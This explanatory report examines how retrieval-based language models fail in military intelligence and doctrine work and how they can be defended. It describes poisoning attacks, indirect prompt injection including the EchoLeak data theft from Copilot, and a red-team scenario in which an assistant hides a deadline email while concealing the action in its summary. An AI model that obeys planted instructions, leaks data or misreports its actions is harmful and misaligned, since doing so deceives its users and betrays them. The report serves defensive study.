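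Even with a grounding instruction to keep the grades, the model will sometimes drop them. It is safer to have ordinary software copy the grade, observation date and source description from the record and print them beside each sentence that cites the report. This works for a sentence based on one report, but when a sentence merges two reports, someone has to decide what grade the combination deserves, because neither report contains a grade for it.

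Air University lists a research question from Air Force units on how to verify that language models comply with ICD 203's standards for objectivity, independence from political considerations and traceability to sources. Software can help with traceability, but objectivity is harder to verify. In a 2025 thesis that accompanies the question, Andrew Keith had ChatGPT and DeepSeek assess and categorize the political objectives in historical wars. ChatGPT agreed with a team of human researchers in 60 percent of cases, and DeepSeek in 53 percent.

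### Doctrine that writers draft with AI

Doctrine writers now use language models, so a model's mistake could enter the approved collection and later be presented as doctrine. DefenseScoop reports that the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate is training its writers to apply approved AI tools immediately. Writers use them to search hundreds of texts for historical examples that illustrate a point, to improve grammar and to generate ideas. The Army acknowledges that the tools invent facts and confuse source materials.

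The writers' use of these tools looks modest so far. Lt. Col. Scott McMahan, a doctrine writer, described giving a tool some initial thoughts and getting back three paragraphs, from which the writers kept one sentence. The directorate's head, Richard Creed Jr., said that "humans will review every line" of what a model produces. The plan also pairs the writers with a specially trained colleague who helps them use the tools.

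Review reduces the risk but does not remove it. As an invented example, suppose AI tools contribute 100 factual statements to each manual, 2 percent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors. About 18 percent of manuals would still be published with at least one of these errors. If a model later repeated one, an officer who checked the citation would find the exact words in a current manual that a senior officer had approved, and the answer would be fully correct by that manual.

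Human writers also make mistakes, and the same reviewers look for them. But one tool can put the same mistake into several manuals, and a writer checking a statement may search the collection that already contains it. The second manual then seems to corroborate the first, as the databases seemed to corroborate one another in 1999. A directorate could limit this by recording which sentences were first drafted by a model and having reviewers check them against sources outside the collection, such as the original test data or an archive.

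If nobody had noticed that the doctrine test was based on an outdated manual, soldiers could have lost marks for giving the current rule. If testers had then used the same answer key to evaluate a retrieval system, they would have penalized the system for finding the current edition.

Chatbot answers can get back into a collection much faster where no directorate reviews what is added. The Army's VictorBot cites soldiers' forum posts, and a soldier can paste a chatbot's answer into a post. The next soldier who asks the same question could get that answer back, with a fellow soldier's post cited as the source.

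## False documents and hidden instructions planted by an adversary

The errors described so far were honest mistakes. An adversary can also plant false text in a collection, choosing what it says and which questions will bring it up. How easy this is depends on who writes the documents.

### Who can write into the collection

Few people write doctrine. To get a false sentence into *Target Validation*, an enemy would need an insider in the directorate or a stolen account, and the reviewers would still have to miss the sentence. Planting false text is easier when a chatbot cites forum posts, as VictorBot does, because anyone with an account can post. Intelligence files are the most exposed, because the enemy wrote much of their contents and collectors look for more enemy material.

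| Document | Who chose the words | What vetting can usually establish |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine manual | A few writers in the force | The force has adopted the text |
| Forum post | Any soldier with an account | A soldier posted it |
| Informant's report | The informant, through a collector | The informant made the statement |
| Intercepted message | The enemy | An enemy unit sent it |
| Captured paper | The enemy | The paper came from an enemy headquarters |
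| Web page | Anyone | The page was online on a given date |

Vetting can show that an intercepted message or a captured paper is authentic, but its contents can still be false. In April 1943 British officers released a body dressed as a Royal Marines major off the coast of Spain, carrying a letter which implied that the Allies would land in Greece. A real general, Archibald Nye, had written and signed it. German intelligence obtained a copy and correctly judged that Nye had signed it, but did not realize that he had written it for them to read. Germany reinforced Greece before the Allies landed in Sicily that July.

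An authentic document may also be unsafe for a model to read. A staff officer can read a captured order to burn all files without obeying it, but a language model might act on it. NATO's letter-and-digit grade does not record that danger. Reviewers also usually look at the page, while the model receives the text that software extracted from it, so reviewers have to check the extracted text to know what the model will read.

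A builder therefore needs to add a field to each passage's record for who wrote the words, since that may not be the person who filed the document. If an analyst pastes a paragraph from a captured paper into a daily summary, a friendly document then contains the adversary's words. If the analyst paraphrases the paragraph instead, a hidden instruction will probably disappear, but a false claim will survive.

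Canedo recommends guarding "the write path into the knowledge base", meaning every route by which text enters it. The models in that study did not detect that the facts they were given belonged to a different question, so they could not be relied on to catch a planted document.

### How few false passages it takes

Researchers call the planting of false documents poisoning. The best-known demonstration is PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) recount in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that five planted passages per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90 percent of the time, and that later attacks needed only one. The collections in these tests held millions of texts.

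A planted passage has to pass two steps, so its chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{false answer})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{adopted}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

A large collection gives little protection at the retrieval step, because a planted passage competes only with passages close to the question, and there are only two of those for Building 14. Once a document is retrieved, models usually follow it even when it contradicts what they learned in training, and they learned nothing about Building 14.

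Newer models still often adopt false passages. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) ran 15 attack scenarios against five models in an ordinary retrieval system. The attacks succeeded in 46.7 percent of scenarios with GPT-5.3, 60 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3 percent with Llama 4. With so few scenarios, GPT-5.3 and Claude differ by only two cases, but GPT-5.3 and Llama 4 differ by seven.

The same study tested an attack that works only if the retriever returns two planted documents together. Vector search alone returned both 38 percent of the time, and every mix of keyword and vector search that the researchers tried reduced this to zero. Many systems already mix the two, so builders can often get this protection with little extra work. It may not hold against an attacker who expects a mixed search. *RAGuard* (2026), which tests a defense against poisoning, cautions that its own attacks were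 designed for vector search and do not represent realistic poisoning of mixed systems.

### Filters that look for planted text

The most common published defense is a filter that scores each retrieved passage and removes suspicious ones before the model processes them. Kumar and Sahaym show that the nearly perfect results reported for many of these filters depend heavily on how researchers built the test data.

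In many test sets, the way researchers produced the planted passages gave them a shared feature that honest documents lacked. Kumar and Sahaym removed only this feature from the original PoisonedRAG passages, and the retriever still returned 93 percent of them for their intended question. One published filter missed 19 percent of the planted passages before the change and 76 percent after it. Of 21 published evaluations of defenses, at least eight used test data with this feature, and another five used data with a different telltale sign.

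A filter also drops honest documents, and 12 of the 21 evaluations did not report how many at the setting they used. Kumar and Sahaym measured this themselves and found that the filter that had missed 19 percent dropped 9.8 percent of honest passages. If the drops are independent, a prompt with five honest passages has a 40 percent chance of losing at least one. If one in 1,000 retrieved passages is planted, fewer than one in 100 of the passages the filter drops would be planted, even at its better detection rate, and an analyst told to check every dropped passage would soon stop doing so.

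Filters that rely on agreement are worse for intelligence work. One looks for contradictions among the retrieved passages and keeps the largest consistent group. It dropped 42 percent of honest passages and took about seven seconds per question on an ordinary desktop processor. Given four summaries that repeat the January report and one report of a clinic, it would remove the report of the clinic.

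A builder can set a filter's threshold by comparing the harm of letting a planted document through with the harm of dropping an honest one. If the first is 99 times as great, the filter should drop anything it rates as more than 1 percent likely to be planted. The ratio can vary within a collection. If a suspicious passage is the only report of a clinic, dropping it could do more harm than letting it through. Kumar and Sahaym built a rule of this kind and found that it changed no decisions in 12 of their 26 settings, because the filter's scores were already clustered near 0 and 1.

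They propose no defense, and they exclude fluent falsehoods from sources with legitimate standing. Such falsehoods are the ordinary case in intelligence work. Nye's letter would have passed all of these filters because nothing about its text was abnormal.

### Answering from each passage separately, then voting

Voting can limit the influence of planted text even when the system doesn't recognize it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately from each passage. Software then combines the answers, for instance by keeping the keywords that appear in enough of them. A planted passage can spoil the answer drawn from it but doesn't affect the other answers.

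Suppose *v* passages would give the true answer and *u* would give a particular false one. If an attacker replaces *m* of the *v* passages with planted ones that support the false answer, the truth still wins as long as

$$v-m>u+m$$

When five passages each get one vote and all give the true answer, an adversary who replaces two of them still loses the vote, three to two. An adversary who replaces three wins. The guarantee against two planted passages is mathematical, so it holds however persuasive the planted text is.

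RobustRAG cut the success rate of poisoning and planted instructions from over 90 percent to about 10 percent. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, it answered 71 percent correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69 percent for ordinary retrieval. For 38 percent of the questions, the researchers proved that the answer would stay correct under any attack within their limit on planted passages.

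The proof holds only if honest passages outnumber planted ones, but for many intelligence questions there is only one true report. Suppose the 20 March report is right that Building 14 is a clinic, and the enemy wants the force to bomb it and be blamed. The enemy lets the force intercept two messages that call the building a headquarters. The vote is then two to one for the false answer, or three to one with the January report, which is honest but out of date.

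Giving better sources more weight helps only in part. If each source is right with probability *r* and the sources are independent, the best weight for each vote is

$$w=\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

A source that is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60 percent of the time has a weight of 0.41, so one very reliable report would outvote two messages of middling reliability. But the March report has a C3 grade, so it would not get a weight like 2.20, and nobody knows *r* for an intercepted message that the enemy may have meant the force to hear. If one enemy headquarters sent both messages, they are also not independent, and a system that allows one vote per origin would count them once. If it also left out the January report, which is past the 14-day limit, the vote would be a tie. A tie is better than a confident wrong answer because it prompts the officer to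 ask for fresh reporting by a different means, such as a drone.

Later work has not removed the need for an honest majority. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which also offers a provable guarantee, plants 20 percent of the retrieved texts in its standard test, rounded down to one of eight. *RAGuard* lists coordinated attacks using several planted documents as an open problem and warns that a measured attack success of zero is "not a guarantee".

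In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) measured the effect of increasing the share of planted passages. They asked Llama 3 8B, a small older model, 100 questions from each of two sets, with five passages per question. A second model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim. The table shows the percentage of clearly judged answers that endorsed it, for three defenses with one or five planted passages.

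| Defense | HotpotQA, one | HotpotQA, five | Natural Questions, one | Natural Questions, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers, then combine (adapted from RobustRAG) | 38 | 71 | 23 | 57 |
| Prompt that warns about unreliable evidence | 66 | 93 | 64 | 91 |
| Filter, then resolve conflicts (TrustRAG) | 11 | 10 | 9 | 3 |

With one planted passage and no defense, the model endorsed the false claim in 35 of 100 answers on HotpotQA and 42 of 100 on Natural Questions. Voting roughly halved the rate on Natural Questions but didn't reduce it on HotpotQA, probably because HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one passage, and a model that sees one passage at a time can't combine them. The officer's question about Building 14 also needs facts from two documents, because the date is in a report and the 14-day limit is in a manual.

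Telling the model to be cautious raised endorsements to 61 and 55 of 100. It is unclear why. A warning is easy to add, so some builders will probably add one and assume that it helps.

TrustRAG's low rates are encouraging, but the questions concern public facts that the model may partly know, which can help it reject a false passage. It would have no such knowledge of Building 14. Dahal and Xiong also tested a detector that looks for unusual retrieval scores. With one planted passage, it caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the false claim. With five, it caught none, presumably because no passage stood out from the others.

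Many studies count an attack as successful whenever the answer contains the attacker's claim, even if the answer rejects it. By that count, TrustRAG prevented 20 false answers on HotpotQA and introduced 20 new ones. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 cases and found that 14 of the 20 new ones mentioned the claim only to question or reject it, which would be useful to an officer.

Strong protection also takes time. *TRIS* (2026) describes a three-layer defense that cut attack success on three sets of questions from 67, 87 and 64 percent to 3, 14 and 4 percent. Accuracy under attack rose from 13–33 percent to 58–76 percent. Against an attacker who knew the design, TRIS needed its third layer, which cut the attack's success on one set from 32 to 15 percent but added 16 to 19 seconds to each question. A patrol under fire can't wait that long, though a staff planning a strike can.

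No published defense can determine whether an individual report is true, so some planted documents will get through, and the staff will discover them only later. If the system logs the passages behind every answer, then once an analyst exposes a planted document, the staff can find the answers that relied on it and warn the people who received them.

### Why a model can't reliably tell data from orders

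A planted document can also contain an instruction for the model. Security writers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the system, but writes something it later reads. In an example from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve the candidate.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the NCSC in December 2025, compares prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command.

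A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. In the Building 14 example, the prompt is a single text that holds the standing instruction, three passages and the officer's question, and the model computes the next word from all of it. Developers can mark the passages as data or train the model to give its instructions priority, but like the instruction to use only the documents, these measures only change the probabilities of what the model writes. David C writes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the attack to models that combine the data and instruction channels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defenses that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart.

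Military collections are full of genuine orders, which makes it harder to distinguish instructions the model should follow from those it should only report. The model should apply a manual's rule that staff must confirm a building's use, but it should only report the instructions in a captured enemy order. A filter that removed every sentence in the form of an order would delete most of the doctrine and a good part of the intelligence. The model should treat a sentence according to who wrote it, which the wording doesn't show.

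### Why harm grows with tools

In a system that only answers questions, a planted instruction can distort an answer or cause an omission. If the system has tools, which are functions that software runs at the model's request, the instruction can also cause actions.

| What the system can do | What a planted instruction could cause |
|---|---|
| Answer from retrieved passages | The answer leaves out the clinic report |
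| Run further searches | Secret files on other subjects enter the conversation |
| Write to the collection | False text reaches later users |
| Send messages or contact outside servers | Secrets leave the network |

David C advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls one combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. An intelligence assistant necessarily has the first two, so a designer can only remove the third. A closed network cuts the route to the internet, but it does not stop a message from an officer cleared for secret files to one who isn't.

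### EchoLeak

The clearest confirmed case of this combination involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that retrieves from a company's own emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw they called EchoLeak. According to Reddy and Gujral's case study, *EchoLeak*, an outsider without an account could extract a company's data remotely by sending one email. The attack got past several protections, including Microsoft's own classifier for such attacks.

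The EchoLeak attack could steal sensitive data through Microsoft 365 Copilot without any action by the victim. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft classified the flaw as critical, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gave its severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it by June 2025, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

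Copilot enforced its users' permissions, but the attack did not need to break them because Copilot read the email with the permissions of the employee it was serving. Anyone who can email an employee can put text into that employee's collection. An enemy who knows that a force intercepts its messages can put text into that force's collection in the same way.

Attackers have since tried similar methods on the open web. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. An intelligence tool that collects web pages could take in such text even if the attacker was not targeting a military.

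### How often planted instructions succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply concealed it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of an ordinary-looking summary.

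Of about 272,000 attack attempts, 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5 percent) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5 percent). More capable models were not reliably safer. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the NIST center that tests AI models, adds that attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but not the reverse.

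A low success rate per attempt gives little protection when an enemy can easily make many attempts. At 0.5 percent, someone who makes 139 independent attempts has an even chance of at least one success. However, attacks were easier in the competition than they would be for an enemy. Participants saw the conversation, knew which action to aim for and received immediate feedback, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An enemy who plants a paper for a patrol to find will rarely learn what the model did with it. This lack of feedback protects the force less if it runs a downloadable model, since the enemy can download the same one and test against it.

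The success rate of attacks on a single model also varies greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

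Newer models resist hidden instructions better. According to The Decoder, no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of such attacks. These tests cover attacks their designers knew of, and CAISI warns that tests must keep adapting because a system that withstands known attacks may still fail against new ones.

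### Keeping untrusted text away from authority

Official guidance assumes that some attacks will succeed. NIST suggests, for example, using several models with different permissions or letting a model reach untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary software that limit what the system can do, and repeats the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model that reads an enemy message would then have no privileges. David C also advises logging failed tool calls, which may show that an attacker is still testing attacks, and adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

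Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published a design called CaMeL in 2025 that implements this idea in software. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the original design works. One model, the planner, sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model reads the untrusted documents and has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a policy and allows or denies the call.

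Suppose the officer types, "Summarize the latest reporting on Building 14 and send it to the legal adviser." The planner writes three steps: search, summarize, send. The second model reads the reports, including a captured paper with an instruction to send the files elsewhere. That model's output becomes the text of the summary and can't add a step to the program. The recipient's address comes from the officer's request. If it came from a document instead, the policy would deny the call.

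Plain sandboxing, which allows or blocks whole channels, is weaker than CaMeL, which checks each message by the origin of its contents. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still make the model email secrets.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks for agents, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. CaMeL also requires someone to write its policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that the planner writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, and that Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

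Two designs from November 2026 limit what a model may do in other ways. *AgentCap* (2026) grants permissions for a single request, with a budget and a list of forbidden combinations, and checks them whenever the model calls a tool. *SPILLWAY* (2026) takes the permitted targets of an action from the user's task and from structured, read-only results, without having to rerun the model. It also describes an attack in which false metadata inside a document defeated most of the defenses tested, though not CaMeL's strictest policy. A military builder should therefore take a passage's origin, grade and date from the record the software made when the passage arrived, and never from its text.

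All of these designs control a system's actions, but they do much less to keep its statements accurate. In the example, the second model could still follow the instructions in the captured paper and write a summary that leaves out the clinic. The program would run as planned and deliver the false summary to the right legal adviser.

Some staff work also requires the system to take instructions from documents. An officer might ask it to read an order from division and schedule the tasks in it, and a planner that never sees the order can't schedule those tasks. A builder could have software verify that the order came from division's system, have the model list the tasks, and have the officer approve the list before the system acts on it.

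A model that reads enemy text needs tighter limits. It could fill in a form with fixed fields, such as a building number, a date and one of ten permitted descriptions, and software could reject anything else. The form would keep an instruction in a captured document from reaching the messaging tool, but it would not catch a false date. It would also lose detail that an analyst might want, such as a writer's hesitation.

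## Checking each claim against its source

An officer can still receive a wrong statement from a model whose actions are restricted, so many builders add software that compares a finished answer with its sources before anyone reads it. A language model first splits the answer into claims, each of which can be true or false on its own. The software pairs each claim with the passage the answer cites for it, and a model judges whether the passage supports the claim. If it doesn't, the software deletes the claim, flags it for the reader or has a model rewrite it.

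Suppose the system answers, "A B2 report of 20 March identifies Building 14 as an enemy headquarters, and it meets the 14-day limit."

| Claim | Cited passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A report of 20 March identifies Building 14 as an enemy headquarters | March report | Contradicted |
| That report has a B2 grade | March report | Contradicted, if the passage includes the grade |
| Reports must be no more than 14 days old | *Target Validation*, 2025 | Supported |
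| The report of 20 March is no more than 14 days old | March report | Supported, if the checker knows today's date |

A single verdict on the whole sentence would not show which half was wrong. But splitting the sentence into claims also causes problems. Nobody can check "it meets the 14-day limit" until the software replaces "it" with the report, and a checker that sees only the cited passage may reject the last claim even though it is correct.

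### Primer's RAG-V

Primer, which sells AI software to the US military and intelligence agencies, offers a check of this kind called RAG-Verification, or RAG-V. John Bohannon, the company's vice president of data science, explains it in a white paper for the Army, *A foundation for trustworthy AI in Army intelligence and operations*, and compares it to fact-checking in journalism. For each claim, a language model receives the question, the full answer, the claim and the cited sources, and returns yes or no with an explanation. The software checks all the claims at once, so a long answer takes little longer to check than a short one.

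Primer separates "hard fails", which change information from the source, from "soft fails", which add something true that the source doesn't contain. In one of Bohannon's examples, the model's answer describes the FSB as Russia's federal security service. That description isn't in the retrieved reports, so RAG-V marks it as an error. The flag would be useful to a force that wants answers only from approved documents, because the model has used knowledge from its training despite its instructions.

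RAG-V rewrites only the sentences that fail the check, then checks the full text again, and repeats this until the text passes. Bohannon considered deleting failed sentences instead, but this can leave the answer incomplete or change the meaning of the surrounding paragraph. Rewriting the whole answer wastes effort, since most errors need a change to only one sentence. Most errors need one rewrite, and the most Primer has seen is six. An error that the checker can't detect will remain no matter how many times the text is checked.

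Such errors are easy to miss. One sample answer in the white paper states that the FSB claims to have apprehended British special forces, but the source next to it reports that the FSB claimed to have apprehended a senior figure in the Ukrainian naval special forces. Bohannon uses the answer to show how RAG-V splits text into claims, and lists the false claim without comment.

Primer's figures for how much RAG-V reduces hallucinations differ widely. Primer's *Hard vs. soft RAG fails* (2024) reports that RAG-V cut hallucinations by half. A month later, according to Defense News' *PrimerAI introduces near-zero hallucination update to AI platform*, chief executive Sean Moriarty gave a rate of 0.3 percent, compared with 10 percent for many other platforms. The data sheet *RAG-Verification* gives a drop from 9 to 0.3 percent, and Bohannon gives one from about 10 to 0.1 percent, a reduction of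 about 99 percent. Neither Bohannon nor the data sheet gives the number of questions these figures are based on.

No independent public test of RAG-V appears to exist. An article about it in Breaking Defense (2024) was a sponsored post. In a note now attached to its October 2024 press release, Primer (2024) says it has moved from quoting specific percentages to stressing transparency, traceability and a significantly lower risk of hallucination.

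### What an officer would get from a checker

Independent evidence on similar checkers comes from law. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, built a test of 1,300 short texts at Princeton University. They took 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers drafted with chatbots, and put errors into half of them. The other 300 were statements of court holdings written by language models, most of them wrong. The errors included invented cases, wrong case names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings.

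Models then had to find the errors in 390 of the texts. As agents, they could search legal databases and the web for up to 30 steps per text. Precision is the share of flags that mark a real error, and recall is the share of real errors flagged.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
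| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

The study's summary gives only recall and F1 for GPT-5, but a reader can recover the precision from them. With *P* for precision and *R* for recall,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\quad\text{so}\quad P=\frac{F_1R}{2R-F_1}=\frac{0.550\times0.844}{1.688-0.550}\approx0.41$$

About 59 of every 100 flags therefore counted as false alarms, but Liu and colleagues found that a few of these were correct. The agent had caught more than ten citation errors by the original lawyers.

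False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags an officer sees than they did in the test, because about a quarter of the test citations were wrong and a good system should make fewer mistakes than that. Suppose a staff paper has 100 citations and five are wrong. If the checkers flag the same shares of good and bad citations as in the test, and each flag concerns one citation, the GPT-5 agent would raise about 42 flags, four of them real, and miss one wrong citation. Claude Code would raise about nine flags, three of them real, and miss two wrong citations. An officer who finds only four errors in 42 flags may soon stop reading the flags carefully.

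The GPT-5 agent found 95.2 percent of the altered quotations and 83.2 percent of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8 percent of the wrong page numbers, partly because free legal databases often lack the official page numbers. Missing documents also caused false alarms. Of the 132 correct citations in the test that were absent from CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, Gemini flagged 65.9 percent and GPT-5 flagged 25.0 percent. A military checker that can read every file the answer cites would avoid most of these problems, so its precision could well be higher. Misstated holdings are closer to the errors that concern a military staff, and the GPT-5 agent missed about one in six of them.

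The GPT-5 agent took an average of 15.3 steps per text, or about 4.4 per citation, and it ran out of steps on 29.5 percent of the texts. At that rate, a staff paper with 50 citations would take about 220 steps.

### Choosing a cutoff with a guarantee

Many checkers score each claim, and someone has to choose the score below which the software removes a claim. Conformal methods use data to set this cutoff with a mathematical guarantee. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies these methods to the claims in a language model's answers.

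A builder first collects *n* questions, lets the system answer them, and has experts mark every claim as supported or unsupported. These labeled answers are the calibration set. For question *i*, let *v*ᵢ be the highest score that any unsupported claim received. (If the answer has no unsupported claims, *v*ᵢ counts as lower than any possible score.) The builder then chooses α, the share of answers that may still contain an unsupported claim, sorts the values of *v* from lowest to highest, and takes the *k*th as the cutoff:

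$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,\qquad \hat{q}=v_{(k)}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. In use, the software keeps only the claims that score above the cutoff, and then

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is supported})\ge 1-\alpha$$

If a new question comes from the same mix as the calibration questions, its *v* is equally likely to fall in any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the *k*th calibration value is therefore at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α. When that happens, every unsupported claim in the new answer scores at or below the cutoff, and the software removes it.

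With nine calibration questions and α = 0.2, *k* is 8. If the three highest values of *v* are 0.55, 0.61 and 0.90, the cutoff is 0.61. A strict target requires many labeled questions, because *k* must not exceed *n*. A 99 percent target requires at least 99, and a 99.9 percent target, which would match Bohannon's figure for RAG-V, requires at least 999.

Mohri and Hashimoto tried this with GPT-4, without retrieval, and labeled the answers by hand. Fewer than a third of GPT-4's short biographies were free of unsupported claims. Filtering raised this to about 80 percent but removed roughly half of all claims. The guarantee also holds only on average across possible calibration sets. With only 25 labeled questions in each set, the actual rate varied between sets with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

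Newer work applies the method to retrieval. Rehman and Yeh tested systems that search in several rounds (*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026) and agents that decide when to stop searching (*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, 2026). The table gives their results for two of the models at a 95 percent target.

| System | Questions | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Fully supported, of answers with a claim left |
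|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, several rounds | Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, several rounds | HotpotQA | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, several rounds | TriviaQA | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, agent | Natural Questions | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, agent | HotpotQA | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna, agent | TriviaQA | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

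An empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains nothing false. On Natural Questions, 96 percent of the GPT-4o-mini system's answers therefore counted as fully supported, which was above its target, but nine in ten had nothing left in them. Of the answers that still had content, 72 percent were fully supported. Each test used only 60 questions, and language models did the labeling, so the exact figures are uncertain.

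The choice of score determines which true claims a filter deletes. Rehman and Yeh multiply the similarity between the question and a passage by the similarity between the claim and that passage, and take the highest product over all the passages. For Building 14, the January report had a similarity of 0.84 to the officer's question and the March report 0.79. If each claim best matches the report it came from, with a similarity of 0.90, January's headquarters claim scores 0.756 and March's clinic claim 0.711. A cutoff of 0.73 would delete the clinic claim and keep the headquarters claim, and the remaining answer would count as fully supported.

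Scores that directly measure whether a source supports a claim are a better choice. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that small models trained to judge whether one text follows from another scored claims as well as or better than large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. A headquarters cut off from data centers could run such a model on its own computers.

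### Whether combat resembles the calibration set

The guarantee holds only if the questions and answers in use resemble those in the calibration set. Chen and colleagues tested cases where they differed. When they calibrated on claims that GPT-4 had written and then filtered another model's answers, the share of fully supported answers could fall below the target, especially at strict settings. The share also dropped sharply as they replaced more of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Putting enough false claims into the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but many more answers came out empty.

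Doctrine questions probably meet the condition best, since manuals change on known dates and soldiers keep asking about the same things. Combat reporting is much less stable. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) note in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury. A calibration set from a peacetime exercise would not contain the place names, sources or questions of such an operation. An enemy can also change the share of false claims by planting documents, and the staff won't know how many to add to the calibration set in response.

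A staff could recalibrate during the fighting. If each answer has 18 claims and an expert checks each claim in 30 seconds, labeling the 99 answers needed for a 99 percent target takes about 15 hours. That is feasible every week or so, but not after every change at the front or every model update.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies to the full set of questions, not to each answer. Suppose 5 percent of a staff's questions concern targets, and 40 percent of those answers contain an unsupported claim, compared with 3 percent of the other answers. The overall rate is then 4.85 percent, so the system still meets its 95 percent goal. A separate calibration set for targeting questions would expose the problem but would require more labeling.

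### The officer's own check

Someone has to resolve the flagged citations and decide whether to open the unflagged ones. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described a report made with AI that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Planning began before anyone found the error.

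Checking takes time that the tools are meant to save. At 30 seconds per claim, an answer with 18 claims takes nine minutes to verify, but Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports on a product designed for speed. In the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, an official said that the Army had used language models to update 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week, and that a person would need about 10 minutes for each. At that pace, a full human review would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working for a year. Liu and colleagues list several lawyers who told courts that they hadn't checked AI-generated citations because they lacked time.

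Better displays can make checking faster. In *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) present a prototype that shows a summary beside the witness's testimony and highlights the lines behind each statement. In their example, a summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy. The testimony confirms the amount but not the type of policy, so the tool marks the citation as insufficient. They did not test the prototype on users.

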